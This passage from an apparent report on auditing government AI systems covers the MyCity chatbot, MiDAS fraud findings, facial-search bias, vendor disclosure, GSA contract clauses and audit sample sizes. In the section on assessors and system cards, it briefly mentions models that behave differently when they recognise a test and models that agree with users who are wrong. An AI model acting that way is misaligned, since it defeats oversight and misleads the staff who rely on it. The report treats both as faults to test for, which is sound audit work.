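The auditors were right to object, but 71 per cent isn't an error rate either, because annoyed people may be more likely to leave a rating. The auditors' tests found inconsistent answers but didn't measure how common they were. Someone needed to check a random sample of answers against the city's rules. The only record of adversarial testing that the office gave the auditors was a one-page summary from 2023, which didn't show whether anyone had tested for wrong or inconsistent answers. By 4 February 2026, the city had taken the chatbot down. The new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, had called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half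 a million dollars.

Invented text is harder to catch in a private record. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, interviewed 39 social workers from 17 local authorities who had used AI transcription tools, according to Browne Jacobson's *AI transcription in social work records* (2026). Social Work Today reported that one of them said a tool's summary had included suicidal thoughts when the client had never mentioned any. A colleague who reads such a summary in the file may believe the client said it and base care decisions on it.

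The best chance to catch the error is soon after the meeting, while the social worker still remembers it. An authority would learn little from a vendor's test on clear recordings about how a tool handles three people talking over one another in a kitchen. The institute's study relied on interviews, so it shows that these errors happen but not how often. Social workers also reported benefits, including saved time. Writing for the institute in *Scribe and prejudice*, Parker (2026) argues that the tools could give social workers considerably more time with the people in their care but need robust regulation, testing and guidance.

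### Unequal error rates between groups

UK police use facial search to compare a face from, say, a shop's camera with about 19 million custody photographs. They run around 25,000 searches a month, using an algorithm from the company Cognitec, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), a British measurement institute, tested the algorithm. At the setting police used, it returned a match in over 99 per cent of searches when the right person was in the database.

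That figure leaves out searches for people who are not in the database, where any match is a false one. Here the errors were very uneven. The AI Incident Database carries a news report with NPL's results at a lower setting:

| Person in the search image | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

In a thousand such searches for Black women, about 99 would produce a false match, compared with four for Black men. An auditor who broke down the results only by race would have missed that nearly all of the excess false matches among Black people were for women.

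Wilding and Boffey found from police documents that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The chiefs raised the threshold, which is how similar two faces must be before the system reports a potential match. This greatly reduced the bias, but the share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56 to 14 per cent. At 25,000 searches a month, the number of such searches would fall from 14,000 to 3,500. Forces complained about losing leads, and the chiefs reversed the change the following month. Some of the lost leads would have been false, so the drop alone does not show how many real suspects the police would have missed.

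Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, although nobody knows how many people they questioned after a false match. The data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias only that month, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). In *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), it called for all forces to test routinely for bias.

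The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm from another company, Idemia. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that NPL found no false matches in any group within a certain range of thresholds. That is a very good result, but it depends on police staying within the range, and they have already abandoned one safer setting because it produced too few leads. In November 2026, inspectors reported that the search algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced plans for an independent watchdog the same month.

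Similar gaps can appear in written text. Social Work Today also describes a study of summaries of care records from an English local authority. Some models consistently understated women's health needs and were much more likely to use words such as "disabled" and "complex" about men. These gaps are harder to notice because each summary might look reasonable by itself, and the pattern only appears when someone compares many of them.

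### Feedback loops

Some systems influence the data that people later use to judge or retrain them. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of police who pay extra attention to a neighbourhood with an average crime rate. The police record more crime there than elsewhere, and the records then seem to justify the extra attention.

Suppose two districts each have 100 offences a month, and each patrol records five of them. With six patrols in the first district and four in the second, police record 30 offences and 20. If a model then assigns patrols in proportion to recorded crime, it will again send six and four, and the false difference will persist. If it favours the district with more recorded crime more strongly and sends eight and two, police will record 40 offences and 10 the next month.

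Tax examinations and benefit checks carry the same risk because an agency mostly finds errors in the cases it examines. MiDAS had fixed rules, so it could not retrain itself on its own results. The custody database might produce a mild version of this feedback, since each wrongful arrest could add a photograph for later searches to match.

A feedback loop can look like success to an agency, because the model keeps predicting that certain places or people will have problems and staff keep finding them there. A single test before release can't show this, because the loop develops through repeated use. The agency can break the loop by also checking some cases at random.

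### Use beyond the approved purpose

UK police may use a facial match as intelligence (a lead to follow up) but not as evidence. Inspectors found that some investigators did not know this, and that others made too few further enquiries before acting on a match. In a few cases, officers took inappropriate action because they had relied on a match too heavily. Forces had also kept custody photographs they should have deleted, so a search could still return the people in them.

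Sometimes an agency itself extends a system's purpose. In March 2025, New York expanded its MyCity chatbot from business questions to city services in general. When the office running the chatbot reviewed 48 questions that it should have been able to answer, the chatbot had failed on 23 about government services and programmes, including five about childcare. The only test summary the auditors received predated the expansion by more than a year.

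Staff can start using a general-purpose assistant beyond its approved purpose without anyone deciding to extend that purpose. For example, a caseworker who uses it to draft letters may later ask it whether a claimant sounds honest. Pre-release evaluation covers the uses that the vendor and the agency had in mind, so it may miss this one. Usage logs might reveal it if someone compares them with the approved purpose.

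### Wrong steps carried out before review

MiDAS could take a case from suspicion to debt collection automatically. It flagged a discrepancy, sent a questionnaire, found fraud, issued the notices and demanded payment. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days or pay, it moved to seize their tax refunds. The agency could also take money from their wages. One plaintiff, Patti Jo Cahoo, was told to repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty.

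The speed and order of these steps turned a wrong classification into lost money. The US tax authority's tool for pausing suspicious refunds also acts before anyone reviews the case. A pause can hurt someone who needs the money, but the agency can undo it by releasing the refund. A bankruptcy is much harder to undo. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) describes MiDAS claimants who lost homes and vehicles, and others who were still failing credit checks years later.

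Michigan's review led to more than $20.8 million in refunds. In January 2024, almost nine years after the lawsuit began, a court approved a further $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people. On 9 November 2026, Michigan launched the benefits side of a replacement system, MiUI, which the state says will use other databases to identify fraudulent claims. An auditor of MiUI could start by checking what happens when a claimant doesn't reply.

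An ordinary accuracy test scores a system's answers but doesn't measure how soon they have consequences. Agencies that let AI assistants send letters or change records need to test the whole sequence of actions, including whether staff can stop it partway through. Otherwise, they may first learn of an error when someone calls about a missing tax refund.

### Staff who defer to the output or ignore it

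Agencies often respond to concerns about all these failures by promising that a person will check the output. The Home Office, for instance, relies on both a trained operator and the investigating officer to check each facial match. People do catch errors, but the promise of a check gives little indication of how many they will catch.

The best public figures on failures in service come from Michigan, which reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. The state reversed 85 per cent of the 40,195 findings made by computer alone, and 44 per cent of the 22,589 that had also gone to an investigator. The often-quoted figure of 93 per cent comes from an earlier, partial review, in which the state overturned 20,965 of 22,427 findings made by computer alone (Associated Press, 2017).

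Cases in this comparison were not assigned to investigators at random, so the investigators' cases may have been stronger to begin with. The reviewers also overturned every finding that rested only on a claimant's failure to reply, which probably affected the computer's cases more. The division between the two groups is also uncertain. The District Court noted an agency estimate that only about 14.8 per cent of the findings potentially came from "auto-adjudication" as an earlier group of plaintiffs used the term. The figures make it likely that investigators prevented some false findings, but don't show how many.

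Investigators missed many of the system's errors. Staff could decide cases with the same flawed if-then rules as the computer, and they saw the same misleading averaged wages, so even a careful person could reach the same wrong answer. Checks worked better when they drew on new information. In the agency's interim review, 15 per cent of the reversals came after staff contacted the claimant and learned something they hadn't known.

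A facial search picks out the most similar faces from millions, so a false match may well look like the suspect to the person reviewing it. Some social workers spend an hour checking an AI summary, while others under extreme time pressure skim it in minutes, according to CASCAIDr (2026), a British social care advice organisation. Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* reported that the individual social worker may face the professional or legal consequences of an error.

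Staff can also make the opposite mistake and ignore a system that is right. Before MiDAS, a contractor told Michigan's agency that its staff were reluctant to find fraud because they considered it "too punitive on the claimant", and recommended automation partly to change this. The staff's concern about the penalties was reasonable, but Carr also notes that the state's auditor had found that the agency may have missed millions of dollars in overpayments. To determine whether staff or the system is right, someone has to establish the correct answer in a sample of cases, including some where the two agreed, because the rate at which staff reject the system's output doesn't show this.

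Tests before release are a poor guide to how staff will behave months later, but after launch an agency can measure how long reviews take and how often they change the result. It can also add a few unannounced test cases with known errors and see who notices them. The table lists the evidence that can reveal each of the ten failure modes.

| Failure mode | Possible first sign | Evidence able to reveal it |
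|---|---|---|
| Target misses the real aim | Appeals keep succeeding on the same point | Comparison of the target with the legal test, and fresh decisions on a sample of cases |
| Faulty or outdated input | Returned mail, blank fields, blurred images | A sample of records traced back to the original source |
| Drift | The share of cases flagged moves with no change in policy | Recent cases with independently established answers, compared over time |
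| Unannounced change | Scores or answers shift suddenly | The same set of test cases, rerun on a schedule, with a log of versions |
| False answers and invented text | A user or colleague spots an impossible statement | A random sample of answers checked against the rules, or summaries against recordings |
| Unequal error rates | Complaints cluster in one group | Error rates by group, and by combinations such as race and sex, at the setting in use |
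| Staff defer or ignore | Staff accept almost every output, or almost none | Review times, changes made, and test cases with known errors |
| Feedback loop | Flags concentrate where staff already look | Checks on randomly chosen cases |
| Use beyond the approved purpose | Unfamiliar kinds of request in the logs | Logs and staff interviews compared with the approved purpose |
| Action before review | People learn of a decision when they lose money | The time of each step, including when a person first looked at the case |

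## What agencies can learn from vendors

Private companies hold much of the evidence that could expose these failures. A vendor may know that its product performs poorly on blurred photographs, which model it runs on and when that model last changed, while the agency that bought the product knows none of this. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research by Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, who sent open-records requests to 42 US agencies. The agencies consistently lacked basic facts about systems they were already using, such as what the training data was or which details about a person went into a decision.

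### What to ask for, and who has it

Suppose a benefits office buys an assistant that summarises claim files. The vendor wrote the assistant's instructions and designed its screens, but another company's model generates the summaries. If the office asks what data the model was trained on, the vendor may not know. The table lists nine things an agency needs to know about a product like this, and who is likely to know each one.

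| What the agency needs | Who is likely to hold it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use and limits | The vendor for the product, the model provider for the model | The provider may forbid a use that the vendor advertises |
| Training data | The model provider, and the vendor if it did further training | The vendor can describe only its own part |
| Test data and results | Each company, for its own tests | A test of the bare model leaves out the vendor's instructions and the agency's documents |
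| Error rates by group | Often nobody | The vendor may not know claimants' sex or ethnicity |
| Known failures | The vendor's support desk, and other customers | Another agency may have reported the same fault months ago |
| Model version | The model provider, and the vendor if it chose a fixed version | One product name can cover several versions |
| Update history | The provider for the model, the vendor for instructions, filters and software | Either company can change the output without telling the other |
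| Logs | The vendor or its hosting company, sometimes the agency | The company may delete them before an appeal begins |
| Subcontractors | The vendor | Subcontractors may have suppliers of their own |

For each gap, the agency should ask whether the vendor lacks the information or is withholding it. The agency can bargain for information the vendor is withholding. But if nobody has calculated an error rate for older claimants, for example, the agency will have to arrange a test.

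### Three levels of access

Even complete answers are only the vendor's account of its own product. How much an auditor can check independently depends on their access.

Outside researchers can usually only query a system, which is known as black-box access. Queries alone can prove that a fault exists and, with a representative sample of cases and known correct answers, can show roughly how common it is. New York's auditors found that the MyCity chatbot was inconsistent by asking it the same question twice. But these results apply only to the version, settings and kinds of case that the auditor tested, and they rarely reveal the cause. A wrong answer about rubbish disposal could come from the model, an outdated city web page or the vendor's instructions.

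An auditor with white-box access can also examine the model's code and numerical weights. If the model is a simple risk score, the auditor might see that each change of address adds four points, and can then work out exactly whose claims would escape a check without that rule. A large language model has billions of weights, and nobody can read them to learn how it will treat a particular claim. But an auditor can use them to search much more efficiently for inputs that make the model fail, or retrain a copy to see whether bad behaviour comes back. These tests can reveal weaknesses but can't rule out others.

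Some developers publish their models' weights, so an auditor can examine those models without asking permission. But the weights won't show what instructions the vendor added or which documents the agency connected to the model.

The third level is access to development and operating records, such as design documents, test reports, change histories, support tickets and logs of real cases. An auditor can use them to find out why the system works as it does, what changed on a given date and who knew about a problem. Querying the systems could not have shown that New York's technology office had left questions out of its accuracy figure, or that British police chiefs had known about the bias in their facial search since September 2024. However, records can be incomplete, and their writers may have wanted to look good, so the auditor has to compare them with the live system.

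For most agencies, good records and the ability to query the live system are more useful than the model's weights. A benefits office needs to know how many summaries were wrong last month and what changed in March, and it can learn both without inspecting the model's internals. The main exception is a conventional risk score, whose formula may be short enough to read in an afternoon, so an agency has little excuse for not having it.

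### What vendors disclosed in the GovAI FactSheet

The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments formed in 2023, collects information from vendors with a form called the AI FactSheet. The form has 23 open-ended questions on topics such as intended use, training data, performance and governance. More than 300 public bodies use it. The coalition keeps a searchable registry of completed sheets, and vendors usually have to submit one to join the coalition or sell to its members.

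Kuehnert and colleagues studied 39 sheets that vendors had completed by October 2025. Two researchers independently scored the answers on a three-point scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, and settled their disagreements by discussion. One point meant little or no relevant information, two meant partial information and three meant substantive detail. The team also interviewed 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from public agencies, for 60 to 90 minutes each.

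Vendors did best on intended use and its limits, where 16 of the 39 sheets got the top score, but 22 sheets got the lowest score on training data. One vendor wrote that it had used "tens of thousands of images", and another that its data was "collected with proprietary methods". Ten sheets got two points for somewhat better answers. For example, one vendor wrote that its tool for reviewing building permits was trained on old project files shared by cities. It didn't name the cities, so a city with unusual building rules couldn't tell whether the training data included projects under similar rules.

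Vendors documented performance even less well. Of the 39 sheets, 21 gave no results, though 18 of those named a measure, such as accuracy. No sheet got the top score, which required both a method and results. One vendor reported that its staff chatbot scored 79.5 per cent on a measure of precision, against a target of 90, but didn't explain how it had tested this. None of the reported evaluations used a public dataset, so buyers could not easily compare products. Some vendors answered the question about performance with business benefits, such as cutting the time it takes to write a report by 70 to 90 per cent. Those figures are useful, but they don't show whether the faster reports contain more mistakes.

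In interviews, vendors explained why they withheld information. Anything they send to a public body may be released under freedom of information law, and competitors can then read it. Vendors saw their prompts, internal rules of thumb and methods of further training as their advantage over those competitors. Those that had built on another company's model often couldn't answer questions about its training data, even when they were willing. Some also treated the sheet as advertising, and one wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on it. That is reasonable for a page in a public marketplace, and some buyers encouraged it. A finance specialist in one city wanted to hear how a product would solve the problem and didn't care about the programming.

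Kuehnert and colleagues still think the sheets are useful for starting a conversation. One vendor wrote that it managed bias through "a mandatory human review process". A city can then ask who the reviewers are, how long they spend on a case and how often they change the result. A privacy specialist described a vendor that gave an imperfect answer because it trusted the agency not to treat the form as a trap. The researchers advise the coalition not to certify products based on the sheets alone. They suggest combining the sheets with pilots, independent audits and system tests, and letting agencies share their experiences with products they have bought.

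The evidence for this hopeful view is weaker than the evidence for the gaps. The team didn't track any purchases to see whether follow-up questions got better answers, and its members were volunteers in the coalition during the study. The scores also measure how much vendors wrote, with no check on whether it was true. But these vendors had all chosen to take part in a disclosure scheme. If they left out test results this often, vendors outside the scheme are unlikely to disclose more.

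Vendors' answers may be vague partly because of the questions agencies ask. A vendor can answer "What is your current level of performance?" with "high accuracy". It is harder to be vague about how many cases the vendor tested, who decided the correct answers, how many cases the system got wrong and when the test took place. If the vendor has no figures, the agency will at least see that they are missing.

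### Contract terms that keep information coming

A vendor that hopes to make a sale has a reason to answer follow-up questions. That reason weakens after the sale, so the agency needs a contract that requires the vendor to keep answering.

The US Office of Management and Budget's April 2025 memorandum M-25-22 sets out the terms that federal agencies' AI contracts should include. According to Perkins Coie's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*, these terms include performance testing, protection against dependence on one vendor, rights over government data and limits on using non-public data to train commercial systems. The memorandum binds agencies, so the terms bind a vendor only once they are in a contract. It applies to solicitations issued after 1 October 2025, and many systems already in use are older than that.

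Under a second memorandum, M-26-04 of December 2025, agencies that buy a large language model should get at least an acceptable-use policy, a document describing the model, system or data, guidance for users and a way for users to report bad output. The European Union's model contract clauses for public buyers of AI, revised in March 2025, cover technical documentation, logs and audits. They are voluntary and come in a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for the rest.

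The most detailed terms come from the US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other federal agencies. GSA announced its final AI clause on 28 September 2026, and it took effect on 19 October, according to Inside Government Contracts, a law firm's blog. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, explains that the clause deviates from GSA's usual purchasing rules and stays in force until GSA withdraws it or completes formal rulemaking. Officials may add it to existing contracts but don't have to.

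GSA's AI contract clause covers products in which a large language model is a material feature and handles government data, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). It therefore excludes conventional fraud-scoring tools, even though they may affect people more directly than a drafting assistant does. An agency that buys a fraud-scoring tool will have to write similar terms itself. Where the clause applies, it overrides conflicting terms of service, which helps if a vendor's standard terms restrict testing.

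#### The right to test

The government may run its own automated tests on the live system, with the settings its staff use, and the contractor must use its best efforts to supply the tools. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, recommends trying this during the pilot, because a demonstration on a separate copy of the model wouldn't show how the real service behaves. Will reports that the government can test for bias, truthfulness, safety and anything else it chooses, and can suspend use at any time.

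An agency should add a test environment that has the same settings as the live system but can't send letters or start payments. Otherwise, an auditor who submits an invented claim might create a real debt.

#### Logs

For systems that act on their own, the contractor must supply a summary of the recorded steps, including which model handled a request, which sources it retrieved and whether a human reviewer had access. The summary only has to cover what the system actually does and records. If the product can't yet produce one when the agency awards the contract, the contractor must make best efforts to add that ability and offer an alternative in the meantime. Zava suggests pulling one summary during the pilot to see what is missing. An agency could do this with a case that a claimant has already appealed, and check whether the recorded steps would have helped to decide it.

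According to the clause, the summary is not a faithful explanation of the model's reasoning. An auditor can use the summary to show that the assistant opened an outdated policy page, but should be more careful about concluding that the page caused the wrong answer.

#### Notice of changes

Contractors have seven calendar days to report a material change that makes output more biased or less truthful, degrades performance or weakens safeguards. They must describe the change, its purpose, how they evaluated it and the harm they found. Zava points out that the seven days begin when the contractor identifies the change, so the notice may arrive after the public has felt the effects. For the same reason, a contractor that never tests its updates may have nothing to report. An agency can close this gap by requiring notice of every change of model version, good or bad, and then rerunning its own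 test cases.

Agencies get more warning when a model is replaced. The contractor must make reasonable efforts to let the agency use the old and new models side by side for at least 30 days if the new version is major and 15 if it is minor. But when another company controls the old model's retirement, the contractor only has to pass on the news within five business days and make best efforts to provide access to the successor once it is available.

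Zava gives a recent example. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic told developers that one version of its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model would retire on 30 November, 61 days later. A contractor that took all five business days to pass this on would have left an agency 54 days. OpenAI had scheduled its testing dashboard to close on the same date, so a customer might have had to replace its testing tool just when it needed to test a new model. An agency that takes months to approve a study could not assemble test cases from scratch in that time, so it needs to have them ready, with correct answers, before any notice arrives.

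#### Incidents and subcontractors

The GSA clause requires a contractor to notify the government within 72 hours of a material violation of its terms. A wrong answer about housing benefit isn't necessarily a violation, even if 500 people receive it. A contract for a public service should therefore define an incident by its effect on people. For example, it could require notice whenever the vendor learns of a fault that may have affected more than ten cases, including one that another customer found.

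Contractors must also pass the clause's duties on to subcontractors that handle government data. GSA's June draft had tied these duties to a subcontractor's role. Nvidia's head of external affairs argued that they should depend on who handles the data, as they do in the final text. This makes sense for privacy but less for audits, because a company that releases a model for others to run on their own computers never handles the agency's data. It would therefore seem to escape these duties, although it knows the most about how it trained the model.

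#### Leaving

At the end of a contract, the contractor must permanently delete government data and anything developed from it, including backups and any model weights adjusted for the agency, and document the deletion. This protects claimants' privacy but could destroy evidence needed for a later appeal. Lawsuits over Michigan's fraud system went on for almost nine years. The clause allows the government to give different written instructions, so before deletion an agency should ask for the logs, test results and version history in a format it can read without the vendor's software.

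Ending a contract can also be expensive. If the government ends it because the contractor failed, the contractor pays at most 25 per cent of the value of the affected order towards decommissioning. On a $2 million order, the contractor would pay up to $500,000 and the agency would pay the rest of the decommissioning costs.

### Trade secrets and confidential inspection

Vendors object that some of this information is their property. IPWatchdog's *Seizing the Secret Sauce* (2026) explains that when a language model does a task for the government, the vendor's instructions and the government's files go into the same working memory, so logs of the intermediate steps can reveal the vendor's methods along with the government's data. In CGP's *GSA AI Terms and Conditions Comments* (2026), a coalition of government contractors argued that the June draft still departed from common commercial practice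 and so worked against the administration's aim of adopting more commercial AI.

Vendors' concern about logs is fair, because a competitor could learn a lot from their prompts, but they withhold much more of what agencies need than this concern justifies. The FactSheet interviewees wanted to protect prompts, rules of thumb and training methods. A vendor can give an agency the error rate on its own claims, a version number, the date of an update or a list of subcontractors without revealing any of these. The hard cases are mostly training data and detailed logs.

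GSA's June draft addressed the objection by exempting trade secrets from the documentation duties, according to Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). If vendors alone decide what counts as a secret, they could use an exemption like this to withhold almost any document. Taka Ariga, then GAO's chief data scientist, warned about this when GAO published its framework for auditing AI in 2021. The framework relied on rights to audit AI, inspect models and access data, and Ariga said it would be "detrimental long term" if vendors could shield their intellectual property, as quoted in FedScoop's *GAO issues AI accountability framework for agencies*.

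Confidential inspection is a better answer. The vendor lists in advance what it considers secret and why. An auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement then examines the material on the vendor's premises, or on a locked-down computer, and takes away findings but no copies. The auditor can report, for instance, that the assistant is instructed to treat a missing reply as suspicious, without printing the instructions. The vendor may ask the auditor to remove a particular secret from the report, but it can't change a finding, and somebody independent settles any dispute about what is secret.

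This should ease vendors' fear of publicity, but whether it would make them more forthcoming is an open question. Some of the 39 FactSheets had restricted access, and comparing them with the public ones would have given a first indication, but Kuehnert and colleagues didn't report a comparison. Inspection also has a drawback for the people affected by a system, who have to trust an auditor's reading of evidence they can't see. Agencies should therefore reserve inspection for real secrets and publish the error rates.

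### System cards and assessors inside AI companies

Some of the largest model providers now let outsiders examine their confidential work. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to that of its employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. These companies have more valuable secrets than most vendors of benefits software, so a vendor that says any inspection is impossible should have to explain why.

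The assessors' findings will be less useful to an agency that wants to know about its own product. They may show that a provider monitors its models poorly, or that a model behaves differently when it seems to recognise a test. Either would be a good reason for an agency to question its vendor or limit what the system may do by itself. But the assessors are examining the provider and its models. They haven't seen the benefits office's instructions, documents or claimants, and the office has no right to send them questions.

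A system card is the document that a model provider publishes with a new model to describe its tests, safeguards and known weaknesses. An agency can learn from it which uses the provider intended and where the model tended to fail, but not how often the agency's own assistant misreads a medical certificate, for example. The vendor may have trained the model further, and the provider may have updated it since, so the first thing to check is whether the card describes the version the agency is using.

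A card is most useful as a source of test cases. If a provider reports that its model tends to agree with users who are wrong, the benefits office can write 50 requests in which a caseworker misstates the rules, and count how often the assistant agrees.

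## Measuring errors in a running system

Suppose the benefits office runs those 50 requests and the assistant agrees with the mistaken caseworker in five of them. The office then knows that the fault exists, but the true rate could still be anywhere from about 3 to 22 per cent. To narrow that range, it needs more cases, drawn from its ordinary work, and correct answers that don't come from the assistant.

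### A capability audit, step by step

A capability audit starts with a written definition of the task and of an error, because an agency that chooses its definition after seeing the results can pick whichever number it prefers. For an assistant that summarises claim files, an auditor might count a summary as wrong if it omits or misstates a fact that could change the decision, and record spelling mistakes separately. The definition can change the result a great deal. In 2025 Canada's federal government ran public trials of AI Answers, a chatbot that draws on government web pages. In the second trial, experts judged 95 per cent of the answers they checked to be accurate, but only 80.5 per cent to be fully correct and useful, according to the Canada.ca Experience Office (2025), which ran the trial.

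Next, the auditor records the model version, instructions, connected documents, permissions and settings, and keeps them fixed until the test ends. The auditor should also run the same 20 or so cases on the first and last days to catch any unannounced change. If the results differ by more than the usual variation between runs, the system may have changed during the test.

The auditor then draws real cases at random from the agency's recent work, because questions that auditors write themselves can be much harder or easier than the ones people ask. A Canadian audit of human staff illustrates the difference. In early 2025, federal auditors made 167 test calls to the Canada Revenue Agency, the country's tax authority, and scored a representative sample of recorded calls from the public. According to the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025), staff answered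 general questions about individual taxes accurately 17 per cent of the time in the test calls and 50 per cent of the time in the recorded ones. For benefits, the figures were 56 and 89 per cent. General questions make up only about a fifth of calls, so the recorded figures rest on a small part of the sample and the exact gap is uncertain. But accuracy was higher in the recorded calls for all three subjects the auditors covered.

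Establishing the correct answers, or ground truth, usually takes the most work. For the claim files, two experienced caseworkers could each read a file and list the facts that matter before seeing the assistant's summary, and a third could settle disagreements. If they read the summary first, they may overlook whatever it left out. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), a paper on auditing AI-assigned labels, gives a similar reason for hiding outcomes from reviewers. Someone deciding whether a job is remote may lean towards "remote" after seeing that it pays well. Reviewers checking a fraud score shouldn't see the score or know whether the agency stopped the payment.

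The experts also need enough time to check everything. Reviewers at the Canada Revenue Agency had rated every business-tax call in one sample as accurate and complete. The Auditor General of Canada had the same reviews checked and found that 90 per cent of the calls were accurate and only 50 per cent were complete. One reviewer had assessed a single answer and marked the call as accurate, although the other answers were wrong. An auditor should therefore report how often the experts agreed before they discussed a case. A measured error rate of 2 per cent is unreliable if the experts disagreed on 10 per cent of the files.

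The auditor can now run the cases with the permissions that caseworkers have, keep every output and score it against the experts' answers. The results should then be broken down by, for example, age, language and type of claim. The disparate impact ratio, which compares how often a system selects people from different groups, is a separate check that can be calculated without the experts' answers. The agency may not have the data to break down results by group. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine learning model to look for fraud in requests for benefit advances. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) analyses only one legally protected characteristic, age, because fewer than 70 per cent of the claimants whom the model flagged had given usable answers to the optional equality questions.

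Finally, the agency repeats the test after changes to the model, its instructions, the law or the task. It also needs to test on a regular schedule to catch unannounced changes. Australia's technical standard for government AI, in *Undertake ongoing testing and monitoring*, requires periodic tests after deployment but doesn't set an interval, and NIST (2026) lists the right frequency as an open question. A workable compromise is to rerun a small set of cases after every change and repeat the whole audit once a year or after a major change.

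### How many cases to check

An auditor who expects an error rate of *p*, and wants to estimate it to within a margin of *m* either way, needs a random sample of about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

The 1.96 corresponds to 95 per cent confidence: about 95 in 100 samples of this size would give an estimate within the margin of the true error rate. For an expected error rate of 5 per cent and a margin of one percentage point, n = 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01², or about 1,825 cases. The agency's total caseload has little effect on the sample size needed, unless the sample takes up a large part of it.

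Because the formula squares the margin, doubling the margin from one point to two cuts the sample from 1,825 cases to 457. A test on 200 closed claims gives a margin of about three points. If two experts each spend 20 minutes on a file, 1,825 files take more than 1,200 hours of their time and 457 take about 300. Most agencies would do better to start with the smaller sample and review more files only if a more precise answer would change what they do.

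People tend to overestimate how much they can conclude from a test that finds no errors. If a system gets 1 per cent of cases wrong, there is about a 5 per cent chance of finding no errors in 300 random cases (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A perfect score on 300 cases therefore can't rule out an error rate near 1 per cent, which would mean about 1,000 wrong results a year in a service that handles 100,000 claims annually. For any test that finds no errors, dividing three by the number of cases gives this approximate upper limit on the error rate.

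Comparing two groups takes larger samples still. For error rates p₁ and p₂, the number of cases needed in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 0.84 gives the test 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it is real. To tell a rate of 5 per cent from one of 8 per cent, an auditor needs about 1,055 cases in each group. With only 200 in each, the auditor would miss the difference more than three times in four, and the agency might then announce that it had found no evidence of bias.

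If one of the groups makes up 5 per cent of claimants, a simple random sample would need about 21,100 claims to include 1,055 from that group. Sampling the smaller group separately requires far fewer claims, but the auditor must then weight the results by each group's true share before calculating an overall rate.

### Why most fraud flags can be wrong

These formulas give the precision of an estimate, but an agency also has to choose which error rate to estimate. Suppose an agency uses a fraud score on 100,000 claims, of which 1 per cent are fraudulent. The score flags 80 per cent of the fraudulent claims and 5 per cent of the honest ones.

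| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Honest | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,750 | 94,250 | 100,000 |

Only 800 of the 5,750 flags (14 per cent) are correct, and the rest fall on honest people. Most flags are wrong because honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones 99 to 1, even though the score rarely flags an honest one. A vendor could truthfully describe this score as 95 per cent accurate, since it classifies 94,850 of the 100,000 claims correctly, but a score that never flagged anyone would be 99 per cent accurate.

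The share of flags that are right also depends on how common fraud is (the base rate). If fraud fell to 0.5 per cent of claims, the same score would produce 400 correct flags and 4,975 wrong ones, so only 7 per cent would be right. An agency that saw this share fall by half might blame a software update when the software hadn't changed. For the same reason, a vendor's result from one agency may not hold at an agency with less fraud.

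Whether 14 per cent is good enough depends on what happens to the people flagged. It might be fine if a caseworker makes a short phone call to check a detail. If the agency stops payments before checking, 4,950 honest people go without their payments so that it can catch 800 frauds.

### Errors among the cases nobody checks

The agency in this example would not normally have the full table. Staff check the 5,750 flagged claims and learn which were fraudulent, but they don't check the other 94,250, so nobody knows about the 200 missed frauds. This is the problem of selective labels, in which the correct answer is known only for cases that someone's decision led to being checked. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) traces the term to a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues on bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody can observe whether that person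 would have returned to court.

This can mislead regulators as easily as it can agencies. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, warn that figures based only on observed outcomes may overstate accuracy where it matters most, for example if the people denied bail would not have reoffended. One of the statistical methods they develop for this situation gives a single answer but assumes that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, those whose outcomes are known don't differ from the rest. That assumption is doubtful in a fraud office, because an investigator may pick out a claim for a reason that is never recorded in the database.

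The most direct remedy is to check some unflagged claims at random, but this may give only a rough estimate of how many frauds the score misses. If 200 of 94,250 unflagged claims were fraudulent, 1,000 random checks would find about two. An auditor who found exactly two could conclude only that the score had missed between about 23 and 680 frauds, so it might be catching anywhere from 54 to 97 per cent of them. The checks are still worth doing because they can reveal a serious failure. If they found 20 frauds, the agency would learn that the score was missing about twice as many as it caught.

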